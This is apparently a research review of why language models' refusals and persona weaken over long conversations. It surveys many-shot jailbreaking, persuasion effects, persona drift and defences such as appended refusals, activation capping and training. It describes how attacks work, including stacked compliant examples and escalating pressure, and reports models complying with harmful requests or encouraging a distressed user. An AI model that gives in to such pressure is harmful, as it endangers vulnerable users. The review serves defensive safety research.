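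In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far more misaligned answers when reckless advice appeared as examples to continue than when the same advice appeared as documents. That difference counts against the fatigue explanation, but both in-context learning and revealed disposition predict it.

Another approach removes the model's earlier answers to see what changes. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user reveals a task, such as a mathematics problem or a database query, piece by piece. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, first completed the conversations normally. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

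Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score by 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations. The replacement also shortened the context, so for 264 of the conversations the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. In those conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one. If the length of the earlier replies had been the problem, restoring it should have removed the gain.

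This separates length from content well, but the conversations were fairly short, and models can still lose accuracy over a hundred turns even when all their earlier answers are right. The replay also keeps the user's messages fixed, whereas a real user who kept getting "Acknowledged" as a reply would soon have written something else.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where revealing the task gradually had made the result worse. At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of these conversations, although most replacements changed nothing. On tasks with a pass or fail score, the researchers had chosen only failed conversations, so a replacement could not make the score worse. The 63.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how often earlier replies do more harm than good.

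A safety researcher could use this method on a conversation that ended in a dangerous answer, replacing the partial concession at turn 20 with neutral text of the same length and testing whether the model refuses again at turn 60. If replacing the concession restored the refusal but replacing a harmless answer did not, this would be good evidence that one concession leads to another. The researcher would also have to test conversations that ended safely, because otherwise the experiment could only detect improvements.

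### Neutral text is not inert

Any test of length needs neutral text, and Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to doubt the usual assumption that such text only takes up space. They studied whether persuading an agent about one subject changes how it works on another, an effect they call persuasion propagation.

An agent first gave its opinion on a controversial topic, such as climate engineering research. In the persuasive condition, it then read an argument for the opposite view and restated that view in its own words. In the neutral condition, it discussed something uncontroversial, such as a cookie recipe, for the same number of turns. In a third condition, it skipped this step. In all three conditions, the agent then wrote a program or researched an unrelated topic on the web. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model.

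| Average result | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time spent coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

Jeong and colleagues report that persuasion increased the time spent on web research by 56% and the number of websites by 16.3%, compared with a neutral conversation. Compared with no conversation, the time rose by only 15% and the number of websites fell slightly. In all three rows, the neutral conversation moved the agent further from its usual behaviour than the persuasive one did.

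The paper notes that results in the persuasive condition were generally closer to those with no conversation, but still concludes that the effect comes from persuasion rather than from any random context. The figures don't support this conclusion very well. Agents that had changed their opinion also behaved much like those that hadn't, which would be surprising if the new opinion caused the change in behaviour. All of these results vary a lot between runs, and in the coding tasks the standard deviations are larger than the averages.

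A follow-up test held the context more nearly constant by replacing the conversation with a short statement, just before the task, that the agent believed or did not believe the claim. Agents averaged 3.2 web searches when told they believed the claim, 4.4 when told they didn't, and 4.3 when given a neutral statement. A few words of irrelevant content therefore changed the agents' behaviour while barely changing the length of the context.

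These experiments measured working habits rather than refusals, but the same mistake could easily happen in a safety test. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests with no earlier conversation, 95% after neutral conversation and 80% after sustained pressure. A researcher who compared only the last two figures would conclude that pressure weakens refusals, when in fact neutral conversation had strengthened them.

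Refusals do seem to be this sensitive. In Jordan's experiment, answering one neutral factual question made all nine models less willing to give a negative opinion afterwards. Refusing an extreme request on an unrelated subject made seven models less willing to answer the next, milder question, but made the two largest Claude Opus models more willing. Jordan did not test a harmless question on an unrelated subject, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the refusal and how much from the change of subject.

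Using real conversations also creates a selection problem, because a researcher can add 350 earlier messages only to an excerpt that has that many before it. Moore and colleagues left out excerpts with too little history, so their long contexts contain only excerpts from far into a conversation, while the short ones appear to include all excerpts. A person's state may well be worse by then, so some of the rise in failures to discourage self-harm could come from the choice of excerpts. Comparing each late excerpt with and without its history would remove this problem.

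### Real coding sessions against filler

Researchers can test length and content together in coding sessions, because these run for thousands of steps and the software sometimes shortens the context partway through. In their ContextEcho benchmark, Ding and colleagues compared real sessions with meaningless filler of equal length. A Claude model scored the tested model's answers to personal questions from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like a standard assistant. They defined drift as the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.38 after filler and 1.67 after the real session, a drift of 0.71.

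Since 17 of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points at equal length, length can't be the whole explanation. The models that did not drift are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 seemed almost unaffected, with a drift of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, which left it little room to sound less like a standard assistant. Its behaviour had clearly changed in a way that the personal questions could not detect. On a separate test that asked for only a single terminal command, its replies were typically seven to ten times as long after real sessions as after filler.

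The size of the drift also depended on the control and the judge. In one later set of comparisons, the drift was 0.20 points relative to one context without meaningful content and 0.68 relative to another. Across the 57 sessions, the average drift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 depending on which of five judges scored it, so some judges found that models sounded slightly more like an assistant after the real sessions.

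When a session gets too long, the coding software compacts it by replacing older text with a summary. This is the closest thing in these sessions to a rest, so if length caused the drift, the model should move back towards its usual behaviour afterwards. Over 169 compactions, the average drift changed by −0.03 points, within the 0.08-point margin the researchers had set for no meaningful change. The learning and disposition explanations can both fit this result, because the model is still reading about the same kind of work.

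However, this is a weaker test of length than it seems, because most measurements gave the model a fixed-size window of about 30,000 characters from the session. The tested context was therefore probably about as long after a compaction as before it. In a smaller check with complete sessions, drift changed by 0.01 points from beginning to end, but the uncertainty range was −0.17 to +0.18, so the true change could be as large as the average drift.

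The unchanged answers to factual questions are evidence against general overload, and so is a test in which three models had to choose the next step in a coding task. The models did better after the relevant session than after an unrelated one of equal length. This advantage presumably came from useful information in the context, because it was close to zero when the session had recently been about a different task. When the researchers counted missing answers as failures, the advantage remained statistically significant in only one model.

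No one has yet tested all 23 models on sessions that they wrote themselves. Running the same comparison with harmful requests instead of personal questions would show whether models that sound less like an assistant after a coding session are also less likely to refuse.

### A design with four kinds of conversation

A better experiment would combine the controls that these studies used separately. Suppose a developer prepares four kinds of conversation, each 20,000 tokens long, and ends every one with a request from the same set of harmful requests:

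- In **neutral talk**, the user asks everyday questions and the assistant answers normally.
- In **refused pressure**, the user keeps pushing for harmful answers and the assistant always declines.
- In **successful pressure**, the user's messages are the same but the assistant gives in.
- In **contempt**, the user asks everyday questions and the assistant answers correctly but treats the user with scorn.

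The developer writes all the replies in advance and makes them the same length, and the tested model writes only the answer to the final request. The table shows four possible sets of results. **All the numbers are invented.** With no earlier conversation, the model refuses 90% of the requests.

| Conversation | Result A | Result B | Result C | Result D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral talk | 60% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
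| Refused pressure | 61% | 92% | 91% | 76% |
| Successful pressure | 58% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Contempt | 60% | 89% | 60% | 77% |

In result A, refusals fall by about the same amount whatever the conversations contain, so length is the likely cause, as the fatigue explanation predicts. The developer should then test the model on harmless tasks in the same contexts. If it has become much worse at those too, it has a general problem with long inputs rather than a weakness in its safety behaviour.

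In result B, refusals fall only if the assistant gave in to the earlier pressure. The user's messages are the same when the assistant refused, so its concessions must be responsible, as the learning explanation predicts. If refusals had also fallen after the assistant resisted the pressure, the user's arguments would have been enough to lower them without any concession to imitate.

In Result C, safety behaviour also weakens after the assistant has shown contempt. The assistant in those conversations never answered a harmful request, so the model must have connected scorn with harmful compliance without an example in the context. Learning from the context can explain the scorn but not this connection, which suggests a character that the model already knew how to write. Result C is therefore the best evidence among the four results for the disposition explanation.

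In result D, neutral talk lowers refusals by 12 points, and concessions lower them by a further 36 compared with refused pressure. Contempt lowers them no more than neutral talk does. The developer could conclude that length has some effect and concessions have a larger one, but would have no sign that the model had revealed a bad character.

With 400 requests per kind of conversation, differences of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be chance. If all 400 requests followed the same conversation, the results would describe only that conversation. It would be better to write 20 conversations of each kind and make 20 requests after each. The developer would need more conversations if results varied widely between conversations of the same kind. There should also be at least two sorts of neutral conversation, since one about recipes, for example, may have effects of its own.

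### What would still confuse learning with disposition?

Even result C would not be conclusive, because the connection between scorn and harmful compliance might come from post-training. Developers train models to avoid both, so a model could learn that the two go together and treat scorn from the assistant as a sign that the usual rules don't apply.

Repeating the experiment on the base model would help show whether the link between contempt and fewer refusals comes from post-training. Several base models refuse about half of harmful requests, so a drop would be detectable. If contempt also made the base model refuse less, the link would have existed before post-training. If it had no effect, post-training would be the more likely source, though this result would be less convincing if the base model also performed poorly in long conversations.

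Result B could also come from an existing tendency that appears only after the context has shown the assistant complying, since the fall in refusals would then look just like learning. The number of examples the model needs doesn't distinguish the two explanations. If the odds of complying start at 1 to 1,000,000 and each example adds 0.4 to the log odds, the model becomes more likely to comply than refuse after about 35 examples. The number is the same if the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each example adds 0.2.

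Researchers can tell these two cases apart if they can read the model's probabilities. The probability with no examples gives the starting odds, and the rate at which the log odds rise as examples are added gives the strength of each example. But the starting odds may be low either because post-training suppressed a behaviour that was once common or because the behaviour was never common.

A cleaner test would compare two behaviours that are equally unlikely at the start of a conversation, only one of which was common in the pretraining text. Arora and colleagues did half of this when they put behaviours into small models' pretraining text, suppressed them, and then brought them back with examples. The other half would be to add a behaviour that the models had never seen, train them until it was as unlikely as the suppressed ones, and count the examples needed to bring out each. With made-up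 numbers, if the old behaviour returned after 20 examples and the new one took 60, pretraining would have left something that made the old one easier to bring out. If both took 60, there would be no detectable trace of the old behaviour left after suppression.

This is much harder with a commercial chatbot. Outsiders don't know what was in its pretraining text, and it isn't obvious which harmless behaviour would be as unfamiliar to it as recommending a dangerous dose.

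The closest published comparison comes from another part of Dai and Patel's study. They began every example answer with the same harmless phrase, such as "Answer:", and measured how often the models copied it when replying to a new harmful request. With 64 examples, half of them harmful, Llama adopted the phrase far more readily than harmful compliance, and used it in 86.9% of its refusals. Gemma's compliance, by contrast, rose by at least 33 percentage points across the mixes tested, but it used "Answer:" in under 3% of replies.

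The two behaviours were not equally unfamiliar or equally suppressed, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests and presumably have no reason to train them against writing "Answer:". This makes it harder to conclude, as a simple reading of the disposition explanation would, that Gemma has a hidden tendency to comply and Llama doesn't. Gemma also complied 19 to 23 percentage points less often when the example answers began with "Sure I can help with that!" than when they had no such opening, whereas Llama and OLMo complied more often. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma suspicious or differed too much from how it normally begins a helpful answer.

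## Which repairs work, and what does their success show?

A successful repair is weak evidence about why safety behaviour weakened in a long context. If a reminder makes a model refuse again, the model may have lost track of its instructions, or the reminder may be a strong new instruction that would have worked whatever the cause. Repairs are more informative when researchers compare versions that differ in one respect, such as the same reminder in two positions.

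After long coding sessions, Ding and colleagues inserted a short scripted exchange that reminded the model of its role and gave an example of the expected kind of reply. Nearly all the models they measured went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Tests with placebo exchanges suggested that the effect was a generic reset, so the content of the reminder may have mattered little. Without this control, the recovery would have looked like good evidence that the models had forgotten their role.

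### Starting again

The most reliable repair is to start a new conversation. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* gives an idea of the size of the effect. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied appropriately 99% of the time with no examples of an assistant complying, and 71% of the time after 48 examples.

Starting a new conversation does almost nothing to identify the cause, because it removes the long text, the bad examples and whatever might have brought out an existing disposition all at once. All three explanations predict that the model will recover.

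Starting a new conversation also discards information that could help a model respond safely, such as a user's earlier mention of suicidal thoughts. A summary could keep some of it, but replacing older text with a summary did not reliably reset the drift in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions.

### Reminding the model of its character

A September 2026 experiment, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared several kinds of reminder. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half from each side. After every four messages, a panel of four models rated how strongly the student had just shown each of 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student gradually stopped seeming to have ADHD.

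The researchers repeated the whole description of the student in some conversations, and in others added two sentences telling the model to remember the description and reflect it naturally. They did this either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved far enough from its first value. In another condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction about the symptoms the student was now showing too little or too much. The table gives the rate of change from the eighth message onwards, when the reminders could first have an effect.

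| Reminder | Change in score per four messages | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.39 | |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | −1.86 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when the score had moved | −1.74 | 27% |
| Whole description, fixed schedule | −1.56 | 35% |
| Whole description, when the score had moved | −1.47 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific symptoms, when the score had moved | −0.32 | 87% |

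Reacting to the score worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. The content of the reminder made much more difference.

If the student faded because the model paid too little attention to the description, repeating the description just before a reply should reverse the fading. This seems to have worked briefly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches in which the whole description was repeated and fell by an average of 5.2 over stretches in which it wasn't. The 5.2-point average includes the opening stretch, before any reminder, so timing may explain part of the difference.

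The software showed the model each reminder for one reply and then removed it, but the reply stayed in the conversation as a recent example of the student in character. If the model mainly copied its own earlier answers, these examples should have slowed the decline after the reminder was removed. They apparently didn't help much, which fits lost attention better than self-imitation.

The success of the instructions about specific symptoms is harder to explain by lost attention alone, because they added information that the original description lacked about which symptoms had faded and how to show them at this point in the conversation. The researchers suggest that the model may retain the description but fail to act on it in a particular situation. This is plausible, and the added information would help in that case, but it would also help a model that had lost track of the description.

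The 87% may also overstate how well the instructions worked, because the same 18 symptoms guided the instructions and determined the score. The separate model also saw the recent conversation and the ratings, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Dropping out of character is also different from safety erosion, since a model that does so may well become safer.

Reminders can also protect refusals. Anil and colleagues tested a context with 205 examples of an assistant helping with deception, which led to a harmful answer 61% of the time. Adding written warnings before and after the context lowered the rate to 2%, while instead adding examples of refusals before it lowered the rate only to 54%.

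### One refusal at the end

Refusals can work much better in another position. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026) describes a defence that always adds the same exchange after the harmful request, just before the model replies. In this exchange, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer after 32 harmful examples.

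| Position of the refusal | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the harmful request | 4.2% |

The rate did not rise above 4.2% even with 256 harmful examples. In GPT-4o, which was harder to mislead in this way, the refusal cut harmful answers from 10.2% to 4.5%. In an attack that escalated over several turns, it cut Llama's harmful answers from 77% to zero. Llama's score on school mathematics fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test.

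Surprisingly, one refusal can outweigh 32 examples, and even 256. The paper treats the examples as a temporary round of training. It found that the activations for a harmful request moved further from those associated with refusing as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. It argues that a refusal counteracts this shift especially strongly because safety training has taught the model to respond to many different harmful requests with a few similar refusals. This argument is theoretical, and the experiments did not measure how strong the refusal's effect is.

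Recency is a simpler explanation, since the text just before a reply may influence it most. Similarly, Dai and Patel found that compliance rose when they moved harmful examples to the end of a context.

Evidence-weighing can also explain the result. A compliant assistant, meaning one that answers everything, would almost never refuse, so one refusal is strong evidence that the assistant is not compliant. Suppose the odds that it is compliant start at 1 to 1,000 and each of 32 examples adds 0.3 to the natural log odds, which raises the probability to about 94%. If a careful assistant is 10,000 times more likely to refuse than a compliant one, a single refusal then lowers that probability to below 0.2%.

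In this simple calculation, the refusal would work equally well in any position, but the table shows that its position matters. The order of events can be evidence, though. An assistant that refuses once and then complies 32 times has apparently given up refusing, while one that complies 32 times and then refuses has apparently stopped complying. A model that took order into account in this way would show the same pattern as one that simply gave more weight to recent text.

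A researcher could separate evidence-weighing from a pure recency effect by telling the model that the exchanges were in random order. If the model is weighing evidence, the refusal's position should then matter less, whereas a pure recency effect should remain. Lost attention would be harder to rule out, because a refusal close to the reply could also compensate for too little attention to older text.

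The comparison of positions also doesn't separate two possible causes. In the last row of the table, the refusal is more recent than in the other rows, but it also comes between the request and the reply. Testing a refusal placed just before the request would show which of these matters. The paper also gives Llama's rate without the defence as 63.5% for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another, but the defence lowers the rate so much that this hardly affects the conclusion.

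### Holding the activations in place

Text added to a context can affect a model in many ways. Lu and colleagues tried a more direct repair, which they call activation capping. It uses the Assistant Axis, which runs from other roles towards the default Assistant. At each chosen layer, the software computes a corrected list of activations:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \max(\tau - h \cdot v,\ 0)\,v.$$

Here $h$ is the original list and $v$ is the axis. Their dot product, $h \cdot v$, measures how far the activations lie towards the Assistant's end. The lowest value the researchers allow is $\tau$, so the method sets a minimum, despite its name. If the dot product is above $\tau$, the maximum in the formula is zero and nothing changes. If it is below $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise it to $\tau$, provided that $v$ has length 1. For example, if $\tau$ is 5 and the dot product is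 3, the maximum is 2, so the formula adds $2v$.

Lu and colleagues set the floor at about the average value for the Assistant's own replies. They applied it at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that each assigned a persona likely to comply and asked a harmful question. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But they chose this setting from many based on its results on these same tests, so the fall might be smaller on new prompts.

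The researchers changed the activations directly and harmful answers became rarer, which is better evidence about whether persona is a cause than a correlation would be. It shows that a model's position along the axis affects its answers, but not that moving away from the Assistant made them harmful in the first place. Lu and colleagues believe that the Assistant's end of the axis partly represents harmlessness itself. If so, pushing a model towards that end would reduce harmful answers whatever had caused them.

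In one of the paper's examples, a prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. The capped model was still willing to play the broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused the unethical requests, so the floor improved the character's behaviour without removing the character. The floor also probably affected many ordinary replies, since about half of them would fall below a floor set at the Assistant's average. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, so a model can give a harmful answer without falling below the floor.

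The 60% figure comes from single questions, so it is weak evidence about long conversations. To test those, Lu and colleagues replayed a few conversations with the same user messages and the floor in place. In one, about a theory of conscious AI, Qwen had originally told a user with worried relatives, "You're touching the edges of something real." The capped model discussed the theory more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had originally encouraged a user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped model recognised that the user was in serious distress.

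These replays are the best evidence that drift along the axis contributes to harm in long conversations, because the user's messages stayed the same and the harm disappeared when the drift could not happen. But the capped model also wrote better replies early on, so its later replies may have been safer partly because it had no bad answers of its own to continue, as the learning explanation would predict. Running the original conversation up to the last message and applying the floor only to the final reply would help separate the two effects. A handful of chosen conversations also can't show how often the repair works.

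*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models such interventions with a formula in which a fixed push on the activations changes only the starting odds, so enough examples can overcome it. The formula predicted how many examples would switch the model's behaviour at each strength of push, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured numbers. Capping might withstand more examples, because its correction grows as the activations move further below the floor. Testing it against hundreds of harmful examples would show whether it does.

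### Training for a lower start or slower learning

Training can make a harmful answer less likely at the start of a conversation, or it can reduce how much each example raises that probability. If every example adds the same amount of evidence, making a harmful answer a thousand times less likely at the start may only double the number of examples needed before the model complies. Halving the effect of each example also doubles that number. If training reduces the effect to zero, adding more examples will not make the model comply.

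Anil and colleagues found that as ordinary safety training went on, harmful answers became less likely when the context contained no examples, but adding bad examples still raised their probability just as fast. The result was the same when they trained models specifically on contexts that contained up to ten bad examples and ended with a good reply, whether they used imitation or reinforcement learning. Arora and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about the post-training of Llama 3.1 8B.

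*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reached the opposite result in 2025. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. In some, an assistant repeatedly insulted users or answered harmful requests, then behaved properly in its last reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two automatic judges, rated appropriate.

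| Bad examples in the context | Insults, before training | Insults, after training | Harmful requests, before training | Harmful requests, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| 4 | 58% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 48 | 4% | 100% | 56% | 98% |

The two versions behaved about equally well with no examples, so the improvement came mainly from a weaker response to the examples. The probabilities confirm this. The researchers fitted a line to show how the model's resistance to an insulting reply changed with the number of examples. Its slope was −0.013 before training, so examples made insults more likely, and 0.001 afterwards. For the harmful requests in the table, the slope was still −0.011 after training, so more examples still weakened the model's resistance. The researchers project that harmful answers to these requests would start to appear at around 256 examples,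 which would need about four times the context length they used.

The retrained model could still learn from examples. Without any instructions, it learned to label strings of ones and zeros as odd or even just as well as before. It also refused harmless requests less often. However, judges preferred the original model's replies in long, harmless conversations, possibly because the retrained model explained less and used fewer lists.

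This training succeeded where Anil and colleagues' had failed, and the researchers credit the half of their many-shot training contexts that presented the bad exchanges inside a user's message, with invented labels for the speakers. They report that without these contexts, the training did not generalise beyond its own examples. Length may also have helped, since their contexts held up to 65 bad examples, while Anil and colleagues used at most ten.

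Less encouragingly, the model may have learned to refuse when the context is full of bad answers, rather than to give each bad answer less weight. Both would flatten the curve, but only giving each bad answer less weight would clearly help in an ordinary conversation where the model has made two or three concessions among many harmless replies. The training also protected the model on two sets of harmful requests it had not seen before, but testing it on gradual pressure would be more informative.

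This result is some evidence against the simplest fatigue explanation, because the retrained model behaved well in contexts as long as those in which the original had failed. But training could also teach a model to cope better with length. The result fits the learning explanation better, since the training reduced the effect of bad examples and left useful learning intact. It is weaker evidence about dispositions, because the retrained model may still be able to write as an insulting assistant, though these contexts no longer lead it to do so.

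Other training methods have worked less well. In the tests of the single refusal, two methods designed to resist attacks over several turns reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers after 32 examples from 63.5% to 28% and 25%. The second also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test. These figures cover only one context length, so they can't show whether the methods lowered the starting probability of a harmful answer or the effect of each example.

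*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to respond to a disguised harmful request, such as one presented as role-play, with the same refusal it gives to the plain request. The paper uses single rewritten prompts, but a developer could apply the same idea to long contexts by training the model to answer at turn 60 as it would have answered at turn 1. However, the earlier conversation should sometimes change the answer. A question about painkiller doses deserves a different reply if the user mentioned wanting to die forty turns earlier, so the developer would have to train the model to ignore pressure and bad examples but still respond to warning signs.
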